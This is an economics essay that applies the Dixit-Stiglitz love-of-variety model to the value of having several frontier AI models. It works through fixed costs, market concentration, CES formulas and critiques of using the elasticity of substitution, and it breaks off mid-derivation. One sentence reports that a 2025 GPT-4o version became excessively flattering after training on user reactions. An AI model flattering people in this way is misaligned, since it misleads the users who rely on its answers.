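# Dixit-Stiglitz love of variety and the value of a diverse ecosystem of frontier AI models

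## The argument for many AI models, and the terms it uses

Economists use "love of variety" to mean the gain that buyers get when the range of products on sale grows while prices and their total spending stay the same. Someone with $100 a month for restaurants does better in a town with ten kinds of cooking than in a town with one, if meals cost the same in both. In 1977 Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz put this idea into a mathematical model that economists of trade, growth and industry have used ever since. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), sets how much a larger range is worth in the model. It measures how readily buyers switch between two products when their relative price changes. The more reluctant buyers are to switch, the lower σ is and the more they gain from an extra product.

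A growing share of the world's writing, programming and analysis is done with a handful of AI models, and many people would rather it did not all depend on one. Love of variety seems to offer a reason to want several models, and even a way to estimate the value of having them. Whether this reason is a good one depends on what AI models are like as products, what it costs to create another, and what happens when they go wrong.

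A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Few companies make them. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT series behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, add "maybe xAI", Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Other developers are some months behind and release open models, which anyone may download and run. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in China's National Business Daily, Chinese models receive 89% of what US companies spend on open models, with 61% going to Moonshot AI's Kimi alone.

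### Three reasons to want more than one

People who favor having many AI models may have different benefits in mind. One is that different models suit different users and tasks. Goldstein and Salib observe that some users find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, that ChatGPT may solve a math problem that defeats Claude, and that Claude may write better code. Customers might therefore keep paying for both, even if one is cheaper or better on average. This is love of variety in the economists' sense, because the benefit would remain even if prices never changed and no model ever broke down.

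Another benefit is competition. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Better chips and methods presumably account for much of that, but competition gives sellers a reason to pass the savings on. Flagship models also compete with cheaper ones. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reported that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. Competition doesn't require the models to differ in kind. Firms compete harder when they sell the same thing, because customers have no preference for one firm's product that would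 keep them from switching.

Having many models also provides insurance, because some may still work when others fail. Near-copies add little of this insurance. If two companies run the same model in separate data centers, a customer is protected against an outage at one of them but not against an error in the model itself.

Only the first of these benefits, fit, is love of variety. The other two can be excellent reasons to want several models, but they need their own evidence, and a formula for the value of fit does not automatically measure them.

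### Two routes to a monoculture

Monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, means that most users depend on one model, or on models similar enough to fail in the same cases. It can arise because one firm wins the market, or because several healthy firms all sell much the same model. Market shares reveal only the first case.

The economic case for expecting a single winner is that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Suppose that creating a model costs a fixed sum F, and that each of Q answers then costs c. One firm can serve the market at a cost of F + cQ. Two firms that each create a model spend 2F + cQ in total, however they divide the customers. If their products are identical, society's only benefit from the extra F is competition.

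Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, gave an early and careful version of the worry. They began work in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products running on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI. Training was expensive (an estimated $130 million in computing for Google's Gemini Ultra), while running the finished model was cheap. Because training costs were climbing so fast, a market of any given size could support fewer and fewer firms, which Korinek and Vipra called "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They also thought that a popular product would gather more user data, improve, and so become more popular still, but that this was not the main source of better models. They worried more that a lab with the best model could use it to build the next one faster.

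They did not predict monopoly outright, because the market and the cost of entering it were both growing, and they left open which would grow faster. By the time they published, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4.

Goldstein and Salib, writing two years later, reject the natural-monopoly view. Their main argument is that followers can match the leader a little later for much less money, because the cost of training a model to a given standard halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a result that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its stronger V3 model in late 2024 for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model, but they point out that GPT-4's does too.

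They go further than Korinek and Vipra on user data. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This requires good problems and good virtual environments for practice, and a large customer base provides neither. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

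Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs are small next to the market. Their example is a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, for a company with revenue of over $10 billion. One firm could serve this market for $6 billion and two firms for $7 billion, so duplication adds a sixth to the cost. That is tolerable, but on the strict definition the industry is still a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib reply that a factory can reach capacity, at which point a second firm may build the next one more cheaply than the first. The comparison fits AI poorly, because the owner of a trained model needs more chips to serve more customers, not a second training run. I think most economists would accept that their argument establishes a weaker point, that entry can be profitable and the waste need not be large.

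The size of F therefore matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. Using the group's database up to July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

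These costs cover only the final training run, but most development spending goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. If F is $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the second firm in Goldstein and Salib's illustration raises the cost of serving the market by half instead of by a sixth. But the same breakdown supports their argument about followers, because a company that can see what worked doesn't have to pay for all the experiments that failed.

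The amount of computation used in training may also matter less than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on the training of Anthropic's models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) highlights the most surprising finding, that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later training stages. The very largest may have used more. But a rival with the right methods could come close to the frontier with less hardware than news coverage suggests.

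Fixed costs remain high across the industry. 岳's article puts spending on developing models in 2026 at an annual rate of $102.5 billion, compared with $176.8 billion that businesses spend on using AI. But revenue can grow faster than costs, a question Korinek and Vipra left open. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $16.3 billion, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose less than fourfold, to $8.9 billion. One company's best year is weak evidence of a trend, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion.

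Whether one firm has won depends on the measure. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) each firm's share of what businesses spend on calling models from their own software. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which company's platform each of 162 businesses chose as the main base for its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

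| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model access, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Menlo Ventures |
| Business spending on model access, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |

On the spending figures, the market is an oligopoly of three companies and is becoming more concentrated. Their Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, was about 4,070 in 2026, up from 2,770 a year earlier. (US merger guidelines from 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.) But the lead has changed hands since 2023, when OpenAI held it, and there is no settled winner. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, described card and expense data that showed OpenAI recovering among US businesses in August. EconoTimes' *Google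 Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Google's models drew more money than Anthropic's on November 30 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, though this was only one day on one platform.

This makes the other route to a monoculture more pressing. Korinek and Vipra had already called the leading models of 2024 "close substitutes", based on a public leaderboard where users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The top model had only a 52% chance of beating the runner-up. A nearly even score like this could arise if the two models gave nearly the same answer every time, or if each was far better on half of the requests. Cheap imitation gives some reason to suspect that the models are similar, because the followers who keep the market open do so partly by learning what worked for the leaders.

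### The argument in three premises

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that competition among AI developers would keep the US industry from becoming a "digital monoculture" and make the country more resilient to economic disruption, technological surprise and threats to national security. Korinek and Vipra also hope for a more diverse set of providers, but warn that competing developers may cut corners on safety.

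CSET makes its case in terms of resilience and innovation. It does not use the constant-elasticity (CES) formula at the center of Dixit and Stiglitz's model, and neither do Korinek and Vipra or Goldstein and Salib. The argument that follows is therefore a reconstruction. It joins a standard piece of economics to a common policy view, in the form that someone who wanted the first to support the second would need:

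1. Variety has social value, and σ sets its size.
2. Frontier AI models are varieties in this sense: distinct products within a group of substitutes.
3. That value is a reason to prefer many models to one, including where failures are concerned.

Therefore, society should value a diverse ecosystem of frontier models on this ground.

The argument is attractive because it could let a competition authority or a funding agency calculate the value of diversity rather than only assert that diversity is good. Economists can estimate σ from prices and sales, and an official could then compare the value of another model with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars it costs to create.

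Each premise can fail separately. The first concerns what σ measures, and someone could accept love of variety but doubt that buyers' willingness to switch captures variety's value to society. The second concerns AI models, which may differ too little, or change too quickly, to resemble the products Dixit and Stiglitz had in mind. The third extends the argument from fit to insurance, and is the easiest to overlook because people use "diversity" for both.

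A small example shows why that third step matters. Suppose three models are on the market, and each fails one time in ten. A software company has all three check its code for a dangerous flaw, and suffers harm only if all of them miss it. If the failures are independent, all three miss the flaw with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in a thousand cases. If the models always fail on the same cases, they all miss it once in ten, as often as a single model would. The second risk is a hundred times the first, even though each model's price, market share and failure rate could be the same in both situations.

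## How the elasticity of substitution sets the value of variety

The premise that variety has social value, and that σ sets its size, comes from *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (Dixit and Stiglitz, 1977). Dixit and Stiglitz asked whether a market offers the right range of products, and treated this as a choice between quantity and diversity. When every product has a set-up cost, making fewer products and more of each saves society money but leaves buyers with less variety.

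Many economists of the time presumed that markets with many slightly different products had too many of them. *Monopolistic competition, the Dixit–Stiglitz model, and economic analysis* (Stiglitz, 2017) recalls their reasoning that each firm produced less than the amount that minimized its average cost, so fewer, larger firms could have supplied the same total more cheaply. A similar complaint about AI is that several companies spend billions of dollars training models that do much the same work. Stiglitz answers that the older argument ignored why a firm could raise its price and still keep some customers. Those customers preferred its product, so the extra set-up cost had paid for something they valued.

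### A preference for mixtures

Dixit and Stiglitz start by assuming that someone who is indifferent between one unit of the first product and one unit of the second, (1,0) and (0,1), prefers half a unit of each, (1/2,1/2). Under this assumption, a programmer who would be equally happy with 1,000 answers from Claude or 1,000 from ChatGPT would rather have 500 from each, and could send each question to the model that handles it better. This assumption about tastes does not hold for someone who finds the two models interchangeable.

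The observation let Dixit and Stiglitz avoid more elaborate ways of describing variety, such as placing products along a line or treating them as a portfolio of investments, which would have brought in correlations between products. It also covers both one person using several models and many people each using the one that suits them. Dixit and Stiglitz count both as diversity and describe both with the same function.

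That function is the CES function:

V = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x₁ is the amount that buyers use of the first variety (the number of tokens, say), x₂ the amount of the second, and so on up to n. V is an index of the benefit they get from the whole group. The CES exponent ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. If ρ were 1, V would be the sum of the amounts, and it would make no difference which model supplied them. When ρ is below 1, each further unit of the same variety adds less than the one before, so buyers gain by spreading their use over several. The outer power, 1/ρ, ensures that doubling every amount doubles V. Dixit and Stiglitz rule out ρ at or below zero because V would then fall to zero whenever a single variety was missing, which would mean that nobody could benefit from Claude without also having Gemini.

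The elasticity of substitution follows directly from ρ:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

So σ is 2 when ρ is 0.5, 4 when ρ is 0.75, and 10 when ρ is 0.9. Buyers who maximize V use any two varieties in a ratio that depends only on their relative price, raised to the power σ. If one model's price rises 10% relative to another's, its relative use falls by 17% when σ is 2, 32% when σ is 4, and 61% when σ is 10.

The programmer gets V = 1 from one unit of a single model, whatever σ is. Using half a unit of each of two models instead gives V = 2 if σ = 2, 1.26 if σ = 4, and 1.08 if σ = 10.

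### What another model adds

Suppose that buyers have a budget E and that n models are on sale, all at the same price p. Because the function treats the models alike, buyers do best to divide their money equally. They use x = E/(np) of each. Putting this into the CES function gives

V = (n × x^ρ)^(1/ρ) = n^(1/ρ) × E/(np) = (E/p) × n^(1/ρ − 1)

and since 1/ρ − 1 equals 1/(σ − 1),

V = (E/p) × n^(1/(σ − 1))

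The first factor, E/p, is the total amount of AI the budget buys, and it doesn't change with the number of models. The second factor, love of variety, depends only on n and σ. The table gives its value, starting from one model.

| Number of models | σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ = 10 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.59 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.71 | 1.20 | 1 |

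Going from one model to four thus multiplies V by 4 if σ = 2, by 1.59 if σ = 4, and by 1.17 if σ = 10. If the models are perfect substitutes, V stays the same.

Buyers with one model would be as well off as buyers with four if that model's price fell by 75% (σ = 2), 37% (σ = 4) or 14% (σ = 10). These are large discounts in most industries, but less so in AI, where the price of a given level of performance falls by 37% in about two months at the rate Roodman found. Buyers with four models would therefore always be about two months ahead of buyers with one at σ = 4, more than six months ahead at σ = 2, and about three weeks ahead at σ = 10.

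Each further model raises V by a smaller percentage. At σ = 4, a second model raises V by 26% and a fifth by 7.7%. At σ = 10, the second adds 8% and the fifth 2.5%. At σ = 2, the second adds 100% and the fifth 25%. In absolute terms, the gains shrink more slowly when σ is lower, and at σ = 2 each new model adds the same amount as the one before.

Doubling the number of models raises V by the same percentage whether buyers start with one model or fifty, because the exponent 1/(σ − 1) does not depend on n. Matsuyama and Ushchev (2023), in *Love-for-Variety*, use this exponent as the standard measure of love of variety under CES and report that many economists find its constancy implausible. This is one of several later objections to inferring the value of variety from σ.

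The models in the table are also equally good and equally expensive. If the fifth model were worse than the other four at everything but cost the same, few people would use it and it would add much less than 7.7%.

### Paying for another model

The analysis so far assumes that extra models cost nothing, in which case having more is always at least as good as having fewer. Dixit and Stiglitz give each variety a fixed cost a and a constant cost c per unit of use, as in the natural-monopoly example, where the fixed cost was written F.

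Suppose that society devotes total resources R to the group, and nothing to anything else. If it creates n models, it spends na on creating them and has R − na left to run them, which pays for (R − na)/c units of use in total. Spreading this use equally over the n models gives

V = n^(1/(σ − 1)) × (R − na)/c

One more model raises the first factor, through variety, and lowers the second, because money that goes into creating a model can't also go into running one. The best number is the one at which these two effects balance. In proportional terms, a small increase in n raises the first factor by 1/((σ − 1)n) per model and lowers the second by a/(R − na). Setting the two equal gives R − na = (σ − 1)na, and therefore

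n = R/(σa)

The best number of models rises with the resources available and falls as models become more expensive to create or easier to substitute for one another. The best share of all resources to put into creating models is 1/σ, which is half when σ = 2 and a tenth when σ = 10.

Competing firms arrive at the same number, though none is trying to maximize V. A firm with many rivals loses σ percent of its sales when it raises its price by 1 percent. Its most profitable price is therefore p = cσ/(σ − 1), which leaves 1/σ of its revenue after running costs. If n firms equally divide buyers' total spending R, each has R/(σn) left to cover its fixed cost a. New firms enter as long as this amount is more than a, so entry stops when n = R/(σa).

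The table shows how strongly the results depend on σ when R is $200 billion a year and a is $5 billion. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates, and the numbers of models in the table are not forecasts. The last two columns give V when there are fewer models than the number that maximizes it, as a percentage of the highest V that $200 billion could achieve.

| σ | Best number of models | Cost of creating them | V with three models | V with one model |
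|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | $100 billion | 28% | 10% |
| 4 | 10 | $50 billion | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 4 | $20 billion | over 99% | 93% |

If the three leading companies each offered one model, the industry would be within 1% of the ideal at σ = 10, but at σ = 2 it would give users barely a quarter of what they could have. When σ reaches 40 in this example, the best number of models falls to one and a second would waste $5 billion, as in a textbook natural monopoly.

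With nine models, society spends $45 billion on creating them and $155 billion on running them. If σ = 4, adding a tenth raises V by 3.6% through variety. Getting the same improvement by running the existing nine more would require another 3.6% of $155 billion, or $5.5 billion, so creating the tenth for $5 billion is the better use of the money. An eleventh would add 3.2%, which is worth $4.8 billion in extra use of the other ten, slightly less than the $5 billion it would cost to create.

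The two round numbers are at least realistic. SemiAnalysis (2026) put Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue at about $100 billion in mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. But R and a have to cover the same period. If a model stayed competitive for only six months, its maker would have to pay $5 billion twice a year, and the best numbers would fall by half, to 10, 5 and 2.

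Both quantities also change quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives the company's revenue as nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $11.5 billion for a single quarter afterward, a tenfold rise in the annual rate. If the whole market grew that much while the cost of a model stayed the same, the formula would give ten times as many models, but costs have changed too. For a given σ, the number of models depends only on the ratio of R to a, so Korinek and Vipra were right to ask which of the two would grow faster.

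The formula can be run backward to estimate σ from the industry's spending only if firms are breaking even on current sales. On 岳's figures, developing models costs 58% as much as businesses spend on AI, which would imply a σ of about 1.7 and a very high value for variety. But AI companies are spending investors' money on models for a market they expect to be much larger, so the high ratio could reflect optimism about R as easily as a low σ. The ratio also counts only spending by businesses, although consumers pay for AI too.

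Another difficulty is that frontier AI has few firms. Dixit and Stiglitz assumed a group so large that no single firm's price noticeably affects the group's general price level. When critics challenged this assumption, *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity: Reply* (Dixit and Stiglitz, 1993) answered that the model was intended for large groups. In frontier AI, a price cut by OpenAI changes the average price of AI.

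D'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet (1996), in *On the Dixit-Stiglitz Model of Monopolistic Competition*, worked out what happens when each firm allows for its own effect on the price level. A firm with few rivals has more power over its price than σ alone implies. Its margins are wider, so more firms can cover their fixed costs than under the 1977 shortcut. The difference is small in the example. If buyers spend $200 billion whatever the price, allowing for this effect raises the break-even number of models by 1 − 1/σ, which is always less than one. At σ = 10 it goes from 4 to 4.9, and because the number of models must be whole, the market still has four. With the correction, however, a market with few firms tends slightly toward having too many rather than too few. The correction also leaves out much of what happens among three or four rivals who watch each other closely,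 such as price wars.

### When the market gets the number right

The 1977 paper's most famous result is that the market's number of models matches the best number, and it bears directly on policy. Dixit and Stiglitz compare the market with a constrained optimum, in which a planner chooses the number of products and their prices but can't give any producer a lump-sum subsidy, so each must cover its costs from sales. With CES preferences, the planner chooses the same price, number of products and output of each as the market does, for every value of σ. The economist Edward Chamberlin, who had developed the theory of such markets decades earlier, called their outcome "a sort of ideal", and Dixit and Stiglitz showed under what conditions he was right.

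This is surprising, because a firm deciding whether to enter ignores two effects on society. It ignores the part of its product's value that it can't charge customers for, which leads to too few firms. It also ignores business stealing, the sales it takes from existing producers, which leads to too many. In the example with σ = 4, the tenth firm has revenue of $20 billion, all of which would otherwise have gone to the other nine. Dhingra and Morrow (2019), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity Under Firm Heterogeneity*, show that the two effects cancel exactly under CES preferences but not, in general, under any others. They also prove that the result holds when some firms are more productive than others.

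Someone could therefore accept the CES account of AI models, including a low σ and a high value for variety, and still have no case for government action. An authority that could license models and fix their prices, but not pay subsidies, could not improve on free entry. If σ = 2 and variety is very valuable, firms also have wide margins, so many enter. Love of variety would be a reason to welcome a diverse ecosystem and keep entry open, but any argument for subsidizing more diversity needs another basis.

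One possible source is the rest of the economy. Dixit and Stiglitz also compare the market with an unconstrained optimum, in which the government covers fixed costs out of taxes and every product sells at marginal cost. This optimum has more varieties than the market, each produced in the same amount as in the market. Firms in the market have to charge more than c to recover their fixed costs, so buyers spend too much on other things and too little on the group. Lower prices increase use, and the best way to supply the increase is to add varieties of the same size as before. Zi's *Technical Note* gives a short derivation and adds that the discrepancy disappears when there is nothing else to buy. This is the case when all of R goes to AI, and then even subsidies can't improve on the market.

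In reality, people can also buy things other than AI. Suppose that AI is a small part of the economy and that people spend $200 billion a year on it whatever it costs per token. At marginal-cost prices, the whole $200 billion would go to running models, and the government would pay for creating them. The best number of models would then be σ/(σ − 1) times the number the market produces. That would be 40 instead of 20 at σ = 2, about 13 instead of 10 at σ = 4, and 4.4 instead of 4 at σ = 10. The subsidies would come to $200 billion, $67 billion and $22 billion a year, respectively.

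This is the 1977 paper's strongest argument for publicly funding more AI models, and it isn't specific to AI. The same reasoning would justify subsidies for any product with a fixed cost and a price above marginal cost, from novels to medicines. Dixit and Stiglitz called the conceptual and practical difficulties of such subsidies "clearly formidable" and treated the constrained optimum as the more appropriate standard. The calculation also assumes that raising the taxes costs nothing and that officials can tell a new variety from a copy. If they can't, a company could collect $5 billion for a slightly altered version of an existing model.

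### When substitutability changes with the number of models

The exact match between the market outcome and the constrained optimum depends on σ being constant. When Dixit and Stiglitz let σ vary in the second part of their paper, the market may provide too much or too little variety.

Whether the market has too few firms or too many depends on how a firm's revenue grows compared with the value of its output to buyers. Under CES, the two always rise in the same proportion as the firm expands, so a firm that pursues revenue also pursues value. If revenue rises faster than value in percentage terms, firms grow larger than they should, and there are too few of them because the market can support only so much total output. If revenue rises more slowly than value, firms stay too small and there are too many.

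Dixit and Stiglitz thought the first case was more likely. They argued that products become closer substitutes as more of them enter a group, and that for some common types of preferences this leads to fewer and bigger firms than in the constrained optimum. Closer substitution is plausible for AI models, because a tenth model has less room than a third to differ from all the others. If the rest of the argument is also right, a market left to itself would tend toward a few very large models that everyone uses for everything, even though more models, each somewhat smaller, would serve people better. But Dixit and Stiglitz called this only "some presumption", and it depends on features of demand that nobody has measured for AI.

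Stiglitz later reached a similar presumption with a different argument. He described products by their characteristics and supposed that each buyer has an ideal combination and loses more the further a product is from it. The market provides too many products when they differ in only one characteristic. It provides too few when they differ in more than four if the loss grows in proportion to distance, or more than six if it grows with the square of distance. Most products differ in many ways, so he concluded that there is probably too little diversity.

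AI models differ in speed, tone, length of answer, skill in particular languages and subjects, and readiness to refuse a request, which already makes more than six characteristics. But only those on which buyers' tastes differ count here. Nearly everyone wants a model that is faster, cheaper and more accurate, and a characteristic on which all buyers agree gives no reason for variety. Tone and readiness to refuse are better candidates, because users may disagree about what they want.

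Work by Stiglitz and Steven Salop, however, suggests that more variety can leave buyers worse off when they have to search for the product that suits them. Each new product makes a good match more likely to exist but harder to find. A company that wants to know which AI model is best for its own contracts or code has to test the models, and test them again after every release. Services that choose a model for each request reduce this work if they choose well.

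Because so much depends on such details, Stiglitz advises readers to take a proof that a market of this kind is efficient "with a grain of salt".

### Opera, football and the specialized model

So far, all the models have been equally popular and equally expensive to create. The third part of the 1977 paper drops this symmetry, and a bias appears against products with inelastic demand, whose buyers do not readily give them up when the price rises. These tend to be products that a few people want intensely, such as opera, which is Dixit and Stiglitz's example. A football match attracts many people who would each pay a moderate amount, so a single ticket price collects most of what the match is worth to them. Opera has a small audience, some of whom would pay a great deal. Charging what they would pay drives away everyone else, while a price low enough to fill the house is far below what the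 performance is worth to them. Opera may therefore fail to cover its costs even when its total value to the audience exceeds them.

A specialized AI model can be in the same position. Suppose a model that helps researchers study a group of rare metabolic diseases would cost $60 million to create and almost nothing to run. Ten drug companies would each pay up to $5 million a year for it, and 100 university laboratories would each pay up to $400,000. At a price of $5 million, the developer sells only to the drug companies and takes in $50 million. At $400,000, it sells to everyone and takes in $44 million. No single price covers the cost, so nobody creates the model, even though it would be worth $90 million a year to its users, $30 million more than it costs.

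A new general-purpose assistant, by contrast, would cost $95 million, and 10 million people would each pay up to $10 for it. It takes in $100 million, for a profit and net gain of $5 million. The market therefore supplies the assistant but not the disease model, which would have produced a net gain six times as large. If the assistant is also good enough to satisfy some of the laboratories, it makes the disease model even harder to finance. Stiglitz describes this as a mass-produced good displacing one that gives its buyers much more surplus, and he warns that a profitable entry of this kind can reduce social welfare.

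Dixit and Stiglitz concluded that there is a case for subsidizing opera and taxing football, "provided the distribution of income is optimum". The proviso matters for AI because willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as need. A hedge fund might pay as much for a trading model as a hospital would for a diagnostic one, and the argument as it stands would support subsidizing both.

The bias also gets weaker when a seller can charge different customers different prices. If the developer of the disease model could charge drug companies $5 million and universities $400,000, it would take in the full $90 million and need no help. AI companies often negotiate contracts with large customers, so they can vary their prices more easily than an opera house can. But Stiglitz cautions that better price discrimination doesn't always raise welfare when a market has other imperfections.

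Dixit and Stiglitz also found that the market favors products with low fixed costs and high running costs over products with the reverse, even when the latter would benefit buyers more. AI developers face a roughly similar choice between spending more on training a model and spending less but having it reason for longer over each answer. The result suggests that a market could end up with too many models that are cheap to create and expensive to use.

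An entire type of product can be missing from the market for a related reason. Dixit and Stiglitz consider two groups of products, each of which could completely replace the other, and show that the market may settle on the worse group and stay there. The first product from the better group would have to compete alone against the full range of the worse group, and it could not cover its fixed cost unless the difference between the groups were large. Similarly, a set of specialized AI models might together serve users better than a set of general ones, but the first specialized model covers only one task and gives few customers a reason to switch. Dixit and Stiglitz add that when no outcome is stable, because products from either group can profitably displace the other, keeping the better group in place may require a ban on entry. Love of variety usually supports open entry, but in special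 cases it can support restricting entry.

The bias against specialized models depends in part on who would create them. In the 1977 model each firm makes one product, whereas AI companies sell several models each. Stiglitz notes that a firm with several products considers the sales a new product would take from its existing ones, while an independent entrant ignores the sales it would take from other firms. This can prevent wasteful duplication but weaken competition. It can also make a company with a successful general model slow to release a specialized one that would draw customers away from it. Ownership doesn't affect the factor n^(1/(σ − 1)), where n is the number of models, so ten distinct models give the same V whether they come from one company or ten, as long as the prices are the same.

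## Whether substitutability measures what variety is worth

Given σ, one can use the factor n^(1/(σ − 1)) to calculate the value of another model without measuring how much better off buyers are. Benassy (1996), in *Taste for Variety and Optimum Production Patterns in Monopolistic Competition*, objected that the CES function ties buyers' taste for variety to sellers' market power, because σ also determines how far firms can raise prices above running costs. He called the link "close but arbitrary". Market power depends on how many customers a firm loses when it raises its price a little, whereas the value of variety depends on how much worse off people would be if the product did not exist.

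Benassy's solution is to multiply the CES index by a power of the number of models, so that the gain from variety has its own parameter, ν (nu):

V = n^(ν − 1/(σ − 1)) × (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When all n varieties have the same price p and buyers divide a budget E evenly among them, this becomes V = (E/p) × n^ν. The ordinary CES function is the special case where ν = 1/(σ − 1), which is 1/3 when σ = 4.

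The added factor has no effect on which models people buy, because it is the same whether a buyer spends everything on Claude or splits the money four ways. Two markets can therefore have the same σ, prices and sales but differ in what variety is worth. If σ = 4 in both, but ν is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, going from one model to four makes buyers in the first market four times as well off and leaves buyers in the second no better off.

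The best number of models also changes, to (R/a) × ν/(1 + ν), where R is total resources and a is the fixed cost per model. In the earlier example, where R was $200 billion and a was $5 billion, the first market should have 20 models and the second only one. Free entry produces ten in both because firms' margins depend on σ alone, and ten is the best number only if ν is 1/3.

Benassy's factor depends on how many models exist, whether or not a given person uses them. People benefit from models they never use if ν is above 1/(σ − 1), and are harmed by them if it is below. Either is possible, since a new developer might publish a method that improves everyone's models, but a crowded market might be harder to navigate. The February 1975 draft of Dixit and Stiglitz's paper, reprinted in Brakman and Heijdra's *The Monopolistic Competition Revolution in Retrospect* (2004), had a section called "Diversity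 as a public good", which is missing from the published article. Anyone who relies on such effects needs evidence for them, which prices and sales don't provide.

### Different tastes, same elasticity

Matsuyama and Ushchev show that σ can be a misleading measure of the value of variety even without such side effects. σ reflects how buyers respond to price changes, which depends on how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls from their current level of use. But the value of variety depends on the total benefit of each product, including the first and most useful units.

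Suppose users spend half their AI budget on work where models are hard to replace, with σ = 2, and half on routine work, with σ = 6. When all models cost the same, sales respond to price as if σ were 4, the average of the two. The exponent on n is 0.6, the average of 1/(2 − 1) and 1/(6 − 1), whereas the CES formula with σ = 4 gives 1/3. Matsuyama and Ushchev prove that the CES formula always underestimates love of variety for mixtures of this kind, and that the error has no upper limit.

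The CES formula can also overstate love of variety. Some trade economists replace CES with a function called the translog, in which products become closer substitutes as their number grows. Under the translog, love of variety is exactly half of what the CES formula would give for the same measured elasticity.

The table shows what a fifth model would add if four were on sale and an economist had correctly measured σ as 4.

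| Buyers' tastes | Gain from a fifth model |
|---|---|
| Benassy's function, ν = 0 | 0% |
| Translog | 3.4% |
| Ordinary CES | 7.7% |
| Half of spending at σ = 2, half at σ = 6 | 14% |
| Benassy's function, ν = 1 | 25% |

Matsuyama and Ushchev find that, for three broad families of preferences including the translog, the CES formula overstates love of variety whenever love of variety diminishes as the number of products grows. The error approaches zero when there are very many products, but frontier AI has only a handful of them.

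None of this casts doubt on whether people value variety. Parenti, Ushchev and Thisse (2014), in *Toward a theory of monopolistic competition*, define love of variety without using an elasticity. A buyer has it if she would rather spread a given total over all the available products than over only some of them. Anyone with the preference for mixtures that Dixit and Stiglitz assumed meets this definition. The definition ranks these options but doesn't measure how much she gains from variety.

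### One user with many models, or many users with one each

The CES function also covers one person who uses several varieties, but Witajewski-Baltvilks (2018), in *Green Growth and Taste Heterogeneity*, points out that Chamberlin had in mind a population with different tastes. Chamberlin thought variety was good because a wider range gives each person a better chance of finding something suitable.

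In the late 1980s, Simon Anderson, André de Palma and Jacques-François Thisse showed that both cases can lead to the same demand. Imagine that each person spends a budget y on a single model, and that person i gets a benefit θᵢⱼ from each unit of model j. The budget buys y/pⱼ units at price pⱼ, so the person picks the model with the highest θᵢⱼ/pⱼ. Now let the logarithms of these tastes vary independently across people and models, following a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail) whose spread is μ (mu). The share of people who choose model j is then given by the logit formula, which economists often use for choices among distinct options:

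share of j = pⱼ^(−1/μ) / (p₁^(−1/μ) + … + pₙ^(−1/μ))

Each of these people buys y/pⱼ units, so total use of model j is proportional to pⱼ^(−1 − 1/μ). Under CES it is proportional to pⱼ^(−σ). The two are identical if

σ = 1 + 1/μ

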